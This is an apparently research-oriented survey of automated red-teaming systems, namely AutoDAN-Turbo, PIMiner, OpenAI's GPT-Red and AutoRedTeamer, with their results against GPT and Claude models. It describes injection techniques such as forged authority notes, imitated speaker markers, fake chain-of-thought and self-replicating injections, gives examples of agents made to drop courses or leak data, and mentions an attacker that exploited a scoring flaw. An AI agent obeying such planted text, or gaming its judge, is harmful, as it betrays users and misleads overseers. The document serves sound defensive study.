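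On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 57.7% across eight models, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. However, AutoDAN-Turbo had built part of its library on the same 400 requests. Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same number of iterations, but those methods could not carry anything over. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets, which suggests that familiarity with the requests explains little of its lead. The library did not help against Claude 2.1, the most resistant target, where AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded for 1.6% of requests and simply asking succeeded for 2.0%.

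### How PIMiner mines and reuses strategies

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea of a strategy library to indirect prompt injection. Finding a suitable strategy is harder for its system, PIMiner, than for AutoDAN-Turbo. A jailbreak strategy mainly has to suit the harmful request, whereas an injection has to suit the user's task, the attacker's task and the place where the planted text will appear.

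PIMiner's library started with only a blank form for describing a strategy. PIMiner built the library by attacking GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 scenarios from each of two benchmarks. It made at most ten attempts per scenario, so it ran a target agent no more than 1,600 times.

After each batch of 20 scenarios, an agent called the digester reads all the successful attacks and groups them by mechanism, ignoring differences in wording. If the library already covers a mechanism, the digester adds the new attack as an example. The digester also broadens the description if the mechanism has worked in a new kind of setting. It creates a new file only for a mechanism that no existing file describes. When a strategy keeps failing where its file predicted success, the digester narrows the prediction and records the circumstances. Every edit must cite a specific attempt.

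Each strategy is a human-readable text file that lists the targets and tasks on which the strategy has worked, how it differs from similar ones, its steps, examples and known failure conditions. For a new scenario, a router agent reads a summary of every file and picks up to three. Loading only these files shortened the attacker's input by 43% with one attacker model, whose success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, and by 61% with another, whose success rate rose by 7.5 points.

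The attacker may use one of the chosen strategies, combine them or try something new. It also has the history of its attempts on the current scenario and a summary of earlier scenarios with the same target and benchmark. Before each new attempt, it must write down why the last one failed.

Mining requires gray-box access, meaning the attacker sees the target agent's output at every step, including when the agent reads the planted text. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because many commercial agents have open-source harnesses, so an attacker can build a close copy and practice on it. In the test phase, the attacker sees only the agent's final output and whether the attack succeeded, though a real outsider would not always learn even that much.

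The library stays frozen during testing and the digester does not run, but the digest of earlier scenarios keeps growing, so in later test scenarios the attacker has a record of what worked in earlier ones. PIMiner's success rates are therefore for an attacker that learns from the test set as it goes, with up to ten attempts per scenario. Wang and colleagues measured how much memory contributes by removing it from two cheaper attacker models. Together, the library and the digest raised success by about 20 percentage points with one model and 18 with the other, and each also helped on its own.

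### Results on IPI Arena and AgentDojo

AgentDojo gives agents tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. IPI Arena has 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. It is a stricter test because an attack must meet every criterion of a scenario, and these often include hiding the harmful action from the user (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026, *AutoPI*).

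Wang and colleagues tested PIMiner on 21 scenarios from IPI Arena and 30 from AgentDojo that were not used during mining. Claude Opus 4.7 was the attacker. The table shows how many scenarios PIMiner broke within ten attempts each.

| Target | Attacked during mining? | IPI Arena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Yes | Chart only | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 of 21 (62%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
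| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 of 21 (43%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 of 21 (5%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

The paper shows the results for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both mining targets, only in a bar chart. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 resisted attacks better than the smaller GPT models, but on AgentDojo, GPT-5.1 resisted them no better than GPT-5-nano.

The GPT-5.1 results show that the library can work against a model that was not used to build it. The two successes against Opus 4.5 are too few to show whether that model resists injections in general or only the strategies that PIMiner had learned. The other figures are also imprecise. For 13 successes in 21 scenarios, a 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 79%, which includes the rate for Sonnet 4.5.

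On its first attempt, PIMiner broke 6 of the 21 IPI Arena scenarios (29%) with Sonnet 4.5 as the target. Human attackers in the public competition behind the benchmark averaged 1.0% per attempt against the same model. The human figure averages over many attackers, and PIMiner had already practiced on Sonnet 4.5 in other scenarios from the same benchmark, so the 29-fold difference does not measure how much better PIMiner is than a skilled person.

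Fixed, handwritten injections are a weaker baseline. On AgentDojo, the best of them succeeded in 2% of scenarios with GPT-5-nano and 23% with GPT-4o-mini, while PIMiner succeeded in 53% and 73%. On InjecAgent, a third benchmark, PIMiner succeeded in all 30 test scenarios against each of three small GPT models. TAP's best result was 54% and PAIR's was 32%. Wang and colleagues took those baseline figures from an earlier paper, so PIMiner's lead may come as much from Opus 4.7 as from its memory.

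A better test of the library is to give it to PAIR without changing the attacker model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking GPT-4o-mini on IPI Arena, the library raised PAIR's success rate from 14% to 52%. Building the library cost about $20 in queries to the targets, and the work of PIMiner's own agents would have cost about $127 more without a subscription.

### The weaknesses that readable attacks exploit

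PIMiner ended up with seven strategies, most of which exploit a target's deference to claimed authority. The most common one, which supplied about half of the library's examples, disguises the planted text as an official procedure that the agent must complete before doing what the user asked. In one test scenario, a student asked an assistant running on GPT-5-nano to add a philosophy course. A false note in the course record said the registrar required the student to drop a computer science course first, and the assistant dropped it.

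The note also gave the agent a plausible pretext, since dropping one course to make room for another is a normal part of registration. *PIArena*, a platform for testing injections and defenses, found that defenses have fundamental difficulty when the injected task fits the user's task. In that case, the agent has to notice where the instruction came from.

Models detect this poorly because they do not reliably separate instructions from data. PIMiner's second most common strategy imitates the markers that separate speakers' turns, so that the target treats part of a document as a new message from the user. Damianakis and Psounis cite interpretability research that found a similar confusion inside models, which represent text written in a user's style as the user's text even when it arrives in a tool's output. The strength of this confusion predicts whether an attack will work.

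A model's willingness to play roles matters more in jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tried PAIR's three framings separately on Vicuna, role-play alone succeeded for 82 of the 100 requests. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the success of such attacks to the model's skill at role-play and to safe behavior being tied to the assistant role it learned in training. They cite an experiment in which keeping a model's internal activity close to its usual assistant persona made it more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks.

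Claims of authority were usually PAIR's least effective framing, yet they dominate PIMiner's library. This is probably because the requests differ, though neither study tested that explanation. An expert's endorsement doesn't make it normal for a chatbot to explain a crime, but a registrar could well require a student to drop a course.

The weaknesses also vary between models. According to PIMiner's files, Haiku 4.5 ignored forged speaker markers, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to ignore official-looking notes from third parties. Sonnet was more likely to follow a note that seemed to come from its own user or operator. All eight examples of that strategy came from attacks on Sonnet.

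### What readable attacks gain and lose

Readable attacks need no access to a model's weights, and filters that look for strange text often let them through. One such filter reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. But the same filter cut PAIR's rate on GPT-3.5 from 51% to 17%.

They are also easy to reuse. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker written descriptions of seven techniques to choose from and combine in conversations of up to five turns. Adding a technique requires only another description. With ten conversations per request, the attacker succeeded for 97% of requests on Llama 3.1 and 88% on GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, instead stores what it has learned in its weights, so people can't simply read it or copy it into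 another model.

Because people can read the attacks, they can form an idea of what went wrong. A developer who learns that an agent obeys notes presented as coming from its user knows what to investigate. But a language model generated the explanations in PIMiner's files from the transcripts, so they are hypotheses. To confirm them, a developer would have to change one feature of an attack at a time.

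The main drawback of these methods is that they depend on what the attacker model knows and can write. When Chao and colleagues removed the example attacks from PAIR's instructions, its success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and its prompts became more direct and less creative. A strategy library helps, but results still depend on how well the attacker model uses it. With one fixed set of 21 strategies from AutoDAN-Turbo, success on Gemini Pro ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attacker model. Mining strategies also does not necessarily lead to new kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PIMiner's strategies derive from techniques already in the public literature.

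Familiar techniques are easier to defend against. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* notes that developers can readily write training examples against readable jailbreaks, and cites Llama 2 as a model that resists them well. In the HarmBench results for Llama 2 7B, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9% of requests and GCG on 33%. AutoDAN-Turbo reached 37% on the same model, so prompt-based attacks can match GCG when they draw on a store of strategies.

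The attacker model may also refuse to help. As PAIR's attacker, GPT-3.5 had a success rate of 69%, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspect that this was due to its safety training and its trouble producing the required format. Pavlova and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model trained to be helpful regardless of safety. Damianakis and Psounis found that their attacker could misread requests as malicious, so they worded its instructions neutrally and had it retry. Testers should count these refusals separately, because counting them as failed attacks makes the target look safer than it is.

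Even an attacker model that doesn't refuse tends to repeat what has worked. PIMiner's two most common strategies supply about 80% of the examples in its library, as Damianakis and Psounis also point out. The design may reinforce this concentration, because the router chooses strategies partly by their recorded successes, so a strategy that succeeds early gets more chances to succeed again. Two of the seven strategies have only one example each, too few to show whether they rarely work or PIMiner rarely tried them.

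## GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models

PAIR and PIMiner use ordinary language models as attackers and improve them with instructions, feedback and stored strategies, without changing the models themselves. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, was trained to attack through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. This can produce a much more skilled attacker, but it also encourages the attacker to repeat whatever works, a problem researchers have struggled with since the first attackers trained this way.

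### Earlier trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to try to make a chatbot running on another copy give offensive replies. A trained classifier judged the replies. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker simply wrote half a million questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which drew offensive replies.

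The researchers had expected something like this and included a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's original way of writing. The "invisible" questions came from the version with the weakest penalty. A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded an attacker model directly for variety in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024). A language model first wrote thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts in a row at a goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and earned more for an attack that differed from them. To compare tactics rather than topics, the researchers removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goal. They multiplied the rewards for success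 and variety so that the attacker could not make up for neglecting one by doing well on the other.

The table shows their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity score is higher when the embeddings of the attacks lie further apart.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Trained to succeed | 96% | 0.02 |
| Trained to succeed and to vary its style | 79% | 0.14 |

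These success rates count any reply that a general moderation filter flagged as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goal, the attacker trained only to succeed scored 0% and the attackers trained to vary their attempts scored about 3%, because they had mostly learned to trigger the filter. In a separate experiment on indirect prompt injection, an attack counted as successful only if it passed the test for its specific goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for a prompted attacker.

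*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) described an attacker that OpenAI trained against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator before committing to it and received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see. In one attack, a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. GPT-Red also tests its attacks before committing to one, but it and its targets train at the same time.

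### What GPT-Red may change and see

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker starting from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and describe this as the largest documented safety training run. Most of the training scenarios are ordinary agent tasks that OpenAI already had, such as searching the web, reading email, calling functions or editing code. The researchers turned them into tests by letting the attacker alter something the target reads during the task.

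The threat model (the assumptions about what an adversary can do) lets the attacker control only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. GPT-Red can replace a search result or add a market report to a folder of downloads, but it cannot change how the search tool works or edit the file that holds a user's standing instructions for their agent. It normally sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace.

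GPT-Red can also query the target a limited number of times. In some scenarios it then receives a record of everything the target did, often with the probabilities of the target's tokens. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because the weights stay hidden. But this access provides far more information than an outsider gets from a chat window, and is closer to the gray-box access that PIMiner needs for mining.

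A trained attacker will break these rules if doing so increases its reward, so programs and language models check every attack, and invalid attacks receive a reward of zero. The checks may require an attack to match the format of the tool response it replaces or stay under a length limit. An image that replaces a document must preserve the facts that the user needs. In jailbreak scenarios, the checks reject a request that already contains the harmful material and merely asks for a translation, because the reply would give the user no new information. They also reject messages that no real user would plausibly write.

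Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective, but their assessment was qualitative, and one of their examples shows an attacker exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The target had instructions not to output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program that scored the reply counted Chinese characters as a violation. The researchers write that their attackers commonly use such ambiguities. Some successes in training therefore came from faults in the judge rather than in the target, as in the 2024 experiments.

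### Testing attacks before submitting one

GPT-Red works in a computer terminal with a tool for querying the target model. It writes a draft attack to a file and calls the tool, which inserts the draft into the scenario, runs the target and returns the target's actions and feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. Only the attack it submits counts, so its success rates are per submission, and a successful submission may follow many failed drafts.

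GPT-Red can also write code that tests many drafts at once. In one harmless scenario, the target model had instructions to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote five versions of a message meant to make the target report the second brand, and ran each five times. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red submitted one of the reliable versions. In another scenario, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities.

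Wallace and colleagues tested the value of the query tool separately from the training. The attacker was an internal model without safety training that was instructed, but not trained, to attack. It had to make a GPT-5-series target break its developer's instructions. In one condition, it wrote N attacks independently. In the other, it sent N queries in sequence and could read each result before writing the next. More attempts helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often at the same N, and the gap was widest when N was large.

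An attacker that makes independent attempts doesn't use what it could learn from each failure. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by two percentage points, the tenth attempt has a 23% chance, and the probability of at least one success in ten is about 78%.

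This advantage depends on the attacker's ability to use the feedback. PAIR gained more from restarting its search than from long series of revisions, because its attacker model became repetitive. The attacker in OpenAI's experiment was a much later model and received more detailed feedback, and either difference could explain why longer searches helped.

### One round of self-play

In self-play, a model improves by competing against opponents that are also learning. GPT-Red's opponents were the targets, which the paper calls defenders. Both sides began as capable reasoning models, and each round of training had seven steps:

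1. The training program draws a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the targets.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside web address, along with the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker drafts and tests attacks with the query tool, then submits one. The program discards the test runs.
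4. The program checks that the attack and the scenario are valid, and gives a reward of zero if the attack is not.
5. It inserts the attack at the chosen place and lets the target continue its task from there.
6. It calculates separate rewards for the attacker and the target.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injections, the attacker earns a reward if it reaches the malicious goal with a valid attack. The target earns a reward if it ignores the planted instruction and completes the user's task. If the target ignores the injection but fails to complete the task, neither earns a reward. Requiring task completion matters because a target rewarded only for resisting injections could learn to stop opening email, which would defeat every injection in an inbox but make the agent useless.

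Other scenarios use different rewards. In direct injections, the target usually only has to follow a rule from its developer, so one side often wins exactly when the other loses. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the target tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

In a smaller experiment with one attacker and one target, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the target learned to resist that strategy. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the developer's instructions and developed more complex attacks later. Late versions of the attacker did better than early ones against nearly every version of the target, old or new, which suggests that the attacker had not forgotten its earlier skills.

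Self-play also produced better targets. Wallace and colleagues compared three targets, each trained against a different attacker: an untrained model, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker that learned alongside the target. The self-play target improved fastest and ended up the most robust on direct injections not used in training.

### Why one target was not enough

In early experiments, GPT-Red's developers trained an attacker against a single target, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once an attack worked on that target, training kept rewarding it until the attacker rarely tried anything else. Training the target too helps, because the target eventually learns to resist that attack, but in these experiments it was not enough to keep the attacks varied. Attackers trained against a fixed target used an even narrower range of attacks and did worse against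 unfamiliar models.

Training against varied targets rewards the attacker for probing each target first and then choosing an attack to suit it, because no single attack works on all of them. An attack that succeeds against one target may fail against another that has already learned to resist it. To look for this behavior, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine targets with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many of these attacks did not transfer well.

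That result shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents. It is weaker evidence of variety against any one of them, since an attacker that used one distinct attack against each of the nine targets would produce the same pattern. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks also vary widely within the same scenario, but they base this on reading examples, whereas the 2024 work measured diversity, though imperfectly. Variety matters for defense as well as attack, because a target trained on repetitive attacks can overfit to them and remain vulnerable to others.

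### People and GPT-Red on the same scenarios

OpenAI's blog post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios when attacking GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios, which came from IPI Arena, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues also used to test PIMiner. OpenAI made an internal copy of the benchmark, removed the human-written injections and had GPT-Red write new ones.

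The human attacks came from a public contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. Participants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could also try an attack on a model and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack. In all, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and submitted about 68,000 of them for judging.

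People therefore had query access too, but they worked through a web page and received a verdict only on what they submitted. GPT-Red could also get feedback from judges on its drafts and test them in batches with code. The contest's participants chose which scenarios and models to attack, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the effort behind the human figure was very uneven.

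It is also unclear what OpenAI's 13% figure for humans measures. In the contest, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and the participants together broke at least 35% of scenarios on every model. The 13% matches neither rate. It may be an average over individual human attacks from the contest's collection. If so, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the one GPT-Red selected after testing its drafts, which is little evidence of what a skilled person could do with the same number of tests.

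In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with the query tool, although it had no special training in attacking, so part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from the chance to test and revise. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both have the tool is the fairest measure of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

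PIMiner, whose attacker model had no special training, reached 62% against the same target. The comparison is rough and doesn't show which system is better, because the selection of scenarios and the rules differed. Still, a strong general model with a library of strategies evidently performs quite well.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not produce. The experiment could not have revealed this advantage because it fixed the scenario, the harmful goal and the place for the injection in advance, and left only the wording of the attack open.

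### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system in its own office, a vending machine run by an AI agent called Vendy. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine.

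The successful attack included forged information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Most of the strategies in PIMiner's library exploit the same deference to authority, so the weakness was familiar. More notably, an attack developed in a simulation worked on the live agent. However, the simulation closely resembled the real system, and an outsider would first have had to build something similar. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and was testing new safeguards when it published the result.

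In the third experiment, GPT-Red attacked Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The goal was to make the agent leak data in ten tasks that were new to GPT-Red. The harness let the attacker choose which task to work on next and carry over lessons from one task to another. GPT-5.5 attacked the same tasks in the same harness, and each attacker made three complete runs.

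Both attackers used a similar number of tokens to solve the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept solving them. Because the attackers had the same tools, this experiment gives clearer evidence of the effect of training than the comparison with people does. However, it covered only ten tasks and one fairly weak target.

### Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning

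An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which the attacker's text imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target treats an instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI reports that direct injections of this kind succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red's help. Results were similar on the paper's benchmark for this class, where GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

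OpenAI calls this class of attack novel, and Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. People also used it in the contest, where Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and found that fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. They could not say whether it would work on models that reason before answering, because the contest had switched reasoning off for most of its targets. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 shows whether it works on one such model, since the paper's tests ran GPT-5.1 with a high level of reasoning.

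The fall from 95% to under 10% shows that training can largely fix a known weakness, but it does not measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist a class of attack that GPT-Red has never found.

### Robustness to GPT-Red and robustness in general

OpenAI's most striking figure has the same limitation. By OpenAI's count, only one in 2,000 of the attacker's direct injections (0.05%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 learned from attacks that GPT-Red had written, so this is a test against the model's own sparring partner. The other tests of GPT-5.6 vary in how far they depart from its training:

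| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result | New to GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed on Sol | The particular attacks |
| GPT-Red's injections in IPI Arena scenarios | Under 4% succeed | The scenarios |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, unused datasets and coding tasks | The target succeeds in more than 50% of cases, and 89% in the best group | Stronger attacks, or whole types of task |
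| Human attacks saved from the contest | None succeed | The attackers, but not the methods |

Indirect injections remain much harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for indirect injections from an August update: 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the last two being other versions of the model. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The IPI Arena test also left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

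The difference between 0.05% and 3.77% grows when an attacker can keep trying. If each of 50 independent attempts has the same chance of success, the probability that at least one works is about 2.5% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one. The 85% figure is probably too high for a typical scenario, because successes tend to cluster in vulnerable scenarios. Even so, a 3.77% failure rate is not negligible for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

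The third row of the table is the best evidence of how GPT-5.6 handles unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI measured the strength of GPT-Red's attacks, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also withheld one dataset from each general type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 became more robust on the withheld material during training. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the labels or the scoring, so no model could have reached 100%. GPT-5.6 did generalize, but mostly to stronger attacks from the same attacker.

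GPT-5.6 had a perfect score against human attacks, since the one success the judge recorded turned out on inspection to be a mistake. The score is limited evidence of robustness, even though the attacks did not come from GPT-Red. They were a fixed collection written for older models, most of which had reasoning switched off, while GPT-5.6 ran with a high level of reasoning. Fixed attacks also cannot adapt to the defense, which made them a weak test in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

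GPT-Red adapts within a scenario by querying GPT-5.6 and revising its attack, but it was trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, and Wallace and colleagues expect training against more robust models to produce stronger attackers. A new contest with human attackers, or a search by another laboratory's attacker, would show more about general robustness than a lower failure rate against GPT-Red.

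A model can also become harder to attack by losing capabilities or refusing more requests. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests, which makes the gains more useful, however broad or narrow they are.

New kinds of attack continued to appear after the release of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed one in September. In simulations, agents that read an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up, like a computer worm. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks. Researchers had already described the general idea in 2024. If every successful injection could produce more, a low success rate for each one would be less reassuring.

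### Thin coverage and an unreleased attacker

Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red was trained less on images and other non-text material, attacks that unfold over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek content forbidden by OpenAI's policies. It can still attack in all three ways. In one example, it generated a convincing coffee-shop receipt containing a malicious web address. But when GPT-Red fails to break a model with images or in a long conversation, that is weaker evidence of safety than when it fails with a single text injection. The threat model also omits adversaries who control several of the sources an agent reads and could divide an attack among them.

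OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases. It wants to use the attacker to make its models more robust without giving anyone else a model trained to do harm. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) had already warned that red-teaming can reveal methods that help people misuse a model. The risk is greater with GPT-Red than with a list of known jailbreaks, because GPT-Red can devise new attacks for a system it has not seen before.

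Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments or use GPT-Red to attack another company's models. The paper describes the method, but reproducing it would take a frontier model and an enormous amount of computing power.

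## AutoRedTeamer, a system that chooses attacks from its own record

A tester who lacks the resources to train an attacker like GPT-Red can still use the many attacks that other people have published, but it is hard to know which to try on a given request and in what order. AutoRedTeamer leaves this decision to a language model that consults a record of how each attack has performed so far. One manager controls the whole pool of attacks, whereas Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has one agent for each attack family. Researchers from the security company Virtue AI, Meta and three American universities released AutoRedTeamer in March 2025, and the paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

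### An agent that reads papers and codes attacks

AutoRedTeamer consists of two agents, a strategy proposer that maintains a library of attacks and a red-teaming agent that uses them. The library started with four attacks designed by people. One was PAIR, a complete search in itself, which AutoRedTeamer can call like any other attack. Another was ArtPrompt, which hides sensitive words by drawing them with keyboard characters. The other two were a collection of handwritten jailbreaks and a single prompt by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter.

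To add to these, the strategy proposer searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for jailbreak papers from the past year. It scores each paper on novelty, difference from the attacks already in the library and reported success. From the highest-scoring papers, it proposes some attacks that copy a published method and others that combine ideas from several papers. It considers only methods that work with black-box access, which rules out gradient searches like GCG.

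Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes each attack as a Python program, and the agent tries it on some requests from HarmBench. An attack that succeeds on more than 30% of these requests goes into the library. Otherwise, the agent revises the code.

This threshold keeps out broken programs, but it may also exclude useful attacks. Most of the combinations AutoRedTeamer came to rely on included attacks that did poorly on their own. Few attacks would pass the threshold on a resistant target. Pliny's prompt, the strongest single prompt in the library, succeeded for only 14% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

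### From a risk category to a judged reply

The red-teaming agent can start from a specific request or just the name of a risk. Given "hate speech", its risk analyzer lists components such as coded language and the targeting of particular groups, and settings where they might appear, such as social media or news commentary. The seed prompt generator turns these into test cases, each with a description of the harm, the expected result if the target fails, and a request to send, such as one for a racist tweet.

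The strategy designer picks an attack for each test case, such as rewriting the request in an uncommon dialect. After the target replies, an evaluator uses the analyzer's description of the risk to score the reply from 1 (safe) to 10 (very harmful). A separate relevance checker flags test cases that are no longer about hate speech or are too vague, such as one that never specifies which group to attack. The generator then rewrites or replaces them. The memory records the attack and the result. If the target refused, the strategy designer chooses another attack and applies it on top of the first.

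*AutoRedTeamer* gives individual examples of this. For misinformation, the system combined role-play with an emotional appeal, and GPT-4o wrote a blog post claiming that an official report was deceitful. For breaches of confidentiality, it combined an emotional appeal with a claim of authority. For a category of other criminal activities, it used an uncommon dialect. The researchers did not publish a breakdown of choices by risk, so these examples do not show whether different risks call for different attacks.

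### How past results guide the next choice

The memory has three parts. Long-term memory holds earlier test cases and the attacks used on them, and the system searches it by embedding for cases similar to the current one. A table of statistics lists each attack's success rate, the number of queries it needs and how many times it has been used. Short-term memory lists the attacks already applied to the current test case. The system also tracks how well combinations of attacks succeed, and a user can load the memory from an earlier session.

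The strategy designer is a language model (Mixtral 8x22B, which also runs the red-teaming agent's other modules), and it chooses attacks without a fixed formula. It reads these records and the test case, picks one attack and writes a justification. It is instructed to weigh success against cost, start with attacks that cost nothing, avoid repeating what has failed, and prefer any attack with fewer than ten tries over the one with the best record.

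Unlike a simple table of averages, a language model can take the content of a request into account. But it may not weigh the numbers consistently or follow the rule about ten tries, and a different model might choose different attacks from the same records.

Attacks accumulate on one prompt, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The paper's appendix lists 13 attacks that the strategy proposer added to the original four. The resulting 17 attacks allow 272 ordered pairs and 4,080 ordered triples, too many to test each one on every request. Larger libraries allow far more combinations. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, also use past results to choose combinations. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* puts the number of possible instructions in their setting at more than 8 trillion,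 based on about 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics, with two tactics per query.

### The best-known attack or a rarely used one

Choosing among attacks with uncertain success rates is an example of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each try yields a result but also information about that machine. Suppose that a pool has the following invented record:

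| Attack | Tries | Successes | Observed rate | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 | 24 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Historical setting | 3 | 1 | 33% | 2.57 |

AutoRedTeamer's instructions favor the historical setting because it has had fewer than ten tries. A system that always used the attack with the best record would choose role-play instead. But three tries give little evidence about the historical setting, and if every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is still about a 20% chance that it is the better attack.

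Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard rule for such problems, makes the same choice. It scores each attack i as

observed rate + c √(ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the total number of tries, nᵢ is the number for that attack, and c sets how strongly the rule favors exploration. The table uses c = 2. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each attack from what the record allows and uses the attack with the highest draw. It would choose the historical setting about one time in five.

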